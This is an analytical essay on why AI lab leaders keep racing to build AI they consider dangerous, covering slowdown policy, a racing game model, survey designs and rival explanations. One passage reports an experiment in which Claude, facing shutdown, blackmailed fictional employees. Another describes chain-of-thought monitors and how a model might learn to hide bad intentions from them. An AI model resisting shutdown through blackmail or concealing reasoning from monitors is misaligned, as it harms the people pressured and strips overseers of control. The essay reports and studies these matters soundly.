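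The fifth premise, that the company would stop if it had to, changed during the year. Under the old pledge, Anthropic was supposed to halt if it failed to control a model's risks. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. A halt now depends more on what its leaders believe, and research on escalation of commitment suggests that people running a failing project for a good cause are slow to believe that it cannot succeed. But a fixed rule that forces a halt could also increase the danger if a rival would take over and behave worse.

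### Is the race inevitable?

Amodei's position on slowing down changed a lot in 2026. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* went beyond his earlier support for transparency laws and called for binding rules.

| When | What Amodei wrote about slowing or restricting AI |
|---|---|
| January | Stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is "fundamentally untenable," though limits on chip exports could buy democracies time |
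| June | Governments should be able to block or reverse the release of dangerous models |
| September | Companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models |
| November | The law should set speed limits, but stopping or pausing is still "infeasible and undesirable" |

He seems to be responding to evidence. He attributes the September change to the acceleration of AI research since about the summer and to the Hugging Face incident. He says a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He argues that an extra year or two spent on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk.

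It also shows that his judgment about what was possible wasn't very stable. Less than eight months after he wrote that a substantial slowdown was untenable, he was organizing support for slower progress. Altman and Musk responded favorably. In July, more than 1,000 industry employees, including Amodei, had already called on Washington to back a coordinated slowdown. None of this proves that a slowdown is possible, since approving of one is easy and companies would still have to slow down.

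A belief that the race can't be stopped can help keep it going. Imagine two companies that each value a shared slowdown at 4, racing while the other slows down at 3, a race between both at 2, and slowing down alone at 0. Let q be the chance that the other company slows down. Slowing down is then worth 4q, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q). So slowing down is better when

4q > 3q + 2(1 − q), or q > 2/3

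If both companies put q at 60%, both will race, although each would prefer a shared slowdown. Each will then see the other racing and conclude that it was right to race. But if racing alone were worth 5, no value of q would make slowing down worthwhile, and only outside enforcement would help. These payoffs are invented. A company can easily mistake one situation for the other. Published commitments and independent inspectors help in the first case by giving each company a reason to raise its estimate of q.

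The part of the argument about authoritarian governments is harder to assess. Amodei said in January that he didn't see how democracies could persuade these governments to stop, given the technology's value and the lack of enforcement. By November he was praising White House steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline commits countries to much less than a treaty would, and he still argues that authoritarian states must not get the technology first.

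### What surveys of AI staff would need to ask

No published survey seems to have asked employees of the leading AI companies how much safer they think their own company is than its rivals. The largest survey of the field, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. In answer to one question, they gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Most of these researchers didn't work at the leading companies, and the question was about the danger from AI as a whole, not from any one company.

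The July appeal shows that many insiders want a coordinated slowdown, but not what share of insiders do. Coxon also said that executives "express fear privately" while choosing calmer words for the press. If so, outsiders can't infer private estimates from public ones, and only an anonymous survey would help.

One such survey could detect overconfidence without anyone knowing the true risks. Staff at four companies of equal size would rank all four by how likely each is to cause a catastrophe. If everyone ranked their own company safest, at least three quarters of them would be wrong. People choose employers they trust, as Coxon did when he moved to Anthropic, so some of this preference may not come from working there. Just as many people would be wrong whatever the cause, and their error would matter because each company uses its supposed safety advantage to justify staying in the race.

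### Other explanations for the same conduct

Critics often say that the warnings are advertising. On this view, a product that could end the world must be powerful, and rules modeled on one company's existing practices would burden its competitors more. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Anthropic already has a marketing department and "it is called 'existential risk.'" Quartz says that venture capital funded the platform from which Amodei gave his January warning.

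Marketing is a poor explanation for Hubinger's statement, since few companies would advertise that they have no plan for their most dangerous product. It also doesn't fit Coxon, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his shares vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Marketing better explains some official statements. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports a similar accusation from Amodei, who complains that other executives repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

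His own evidence also weakens one common defense of Anthropic, that speaking out must be sincere because it harms the company. In January he wrote that people had warned him against criticizing government policy, but that Anthropic's valuation had risen more than sixfold in the year it had been doing so. The criticism may still be sincere, but Anthropic has so far been able to speak out without serious financial harm.

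Money could lead people to keep building whether or not they mean what they say. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but says it clearly comes second to his commercial ambitions, because he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock offering. The company went public in November. All of its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which makes ordinary greed a less likely motive. But someone who plans to give a fortune to good causes has a moral reason to want a larger one. The company also has bills to pay, whatever its founders do with their shares. The blog post *We Should Slow Down* (2026) argues that the leading companies have to justify their valuations and pay off debts, so only government can slow them.

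Competition alone may be enough to make people less careful. Fernández Domingos and Han's volunteers had no mission, but they were still less careful when they fell behind. Competition explains well why Anthropic removed its pledge, since the company cited its rivals' behavior as the reason. It also explains why Pachocki recommends a slower pace for the industry while his own company pushes ahead.

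Unlike these motives, a belief in salvation explains why some of these people entered the field when there was little money in it. Amodei says he joined in 2014 because he thought AI would be the best way to speed up medicine, and that he was working on its risks by 2016. The belief does less to explain why an ordinary engineer stays. If AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, one engineer's resignation will hardly change that, and the job pays very well.

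Sound reasoning also belongs on the list. Because several competitors are capable, a company that left might change little except who leads. One careful builder could accept all five premises after an honest review, and another could reject the third or the fifth and resign. Coxon and Hubinger seem to disagree in roughly this way, with similar views of the danger but different views on whether working inside a company reduces it.

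### Caution that the belief may have caused

People who expect their product to threaten humanity have a reason to look for problems, and both companies have published results that made them look bad. Anthropic ran an experiment in which Claude learned of plans to shut it down, and reported that Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees. Other companies' models often did the same in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic also supported state laws that require AI developers to disclose their safety practices, and Amodei now wants governments to have the power to block his company's models.

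Pachocki links caution to the size of the stakes. He writes that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes." OpenAI designed one of its safety methods around that concern. Its reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of bad intentions. If training rewarded thoughts that look good, a model might learn to hide bad ones. So when OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users to avoid pressure to make it presentable.

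According to a footnote, hiding it also made the model harder for competitors to copy. Pachocki says this was the lesser reason, and he may well be right, but a company with no interest in safety could have made the same choice. Any company would also pause tests after a model attacked somebody else's computers, if only to limit its legal liability. The two-week halt in training is stronger evidence because it delayed OpenAI in a close race. Amodei's claim that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission is also stronger evidence, if outsiders can confirm the examples. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

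### Comparisons that could separate the explanations

Anthropic's stock offering provides one test of the money explanation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Anthropic's average testing time before a model release fell from 40 days in the year before the offering to 30 in the year after. If OpenAI's average fell from 35 to 33 days over the same period without an offering, then competition and new technology might account for two of the ten days Anthropic cut, and the offering could have caused the other eight. With only two companies, any other change at one of them could distort the comparison, but researchers could repeat it with OpenAI's planned offering.

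To test whether competition leads to shortcuts, researchers could follow each company as it gains and loses the lead. If it does, companies should test less and delay fewer releases when they fall behind, whatever their founders believe. If a sense of mission has a separate effect, companies that talk about saving humanity should behave differently from companies under the same competitive pressure that don't. They might be more careful, or quicker to excuse their own shortcuts. But founders choose their missions, so even a clear difference could reflect the kind of people who start such companies rather than the effect of the mission itself.

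Private records would be the best evidence on whether executives' warnings are marketing. If executives give higher estimates of the danger in public than in internal messages, and raise them before they seek investment, the critics are right. Coxon describes the reverse, with higher estimates in private than in public. Court cases sometimes make such messages public, as with Altman's 2015 email to Musk.

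Vesting dates could help separate the effect of money from the effect of belief on how staff judge risk. Two engineers who joined a few months apart may have the same job but very different amounts of money at stake. If people just short of a large payment rate the company as safer than colleagues who have just received one do, the payment is probably affecting their judgment, or at least what they are willing to say.

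If several companies admitted outside evaluators, researchers could test builders' trust in themselves more directly. Before each inspection, staff would write down how many serious gaps they expected the evaluators to find at their own company and at a rival. If they expected two at their own company and six at the rival, and the evaluators found six at both, they would have judged the rival correctly but overrated themselves. Collecting these forecasts would take the companies almost no time or money.
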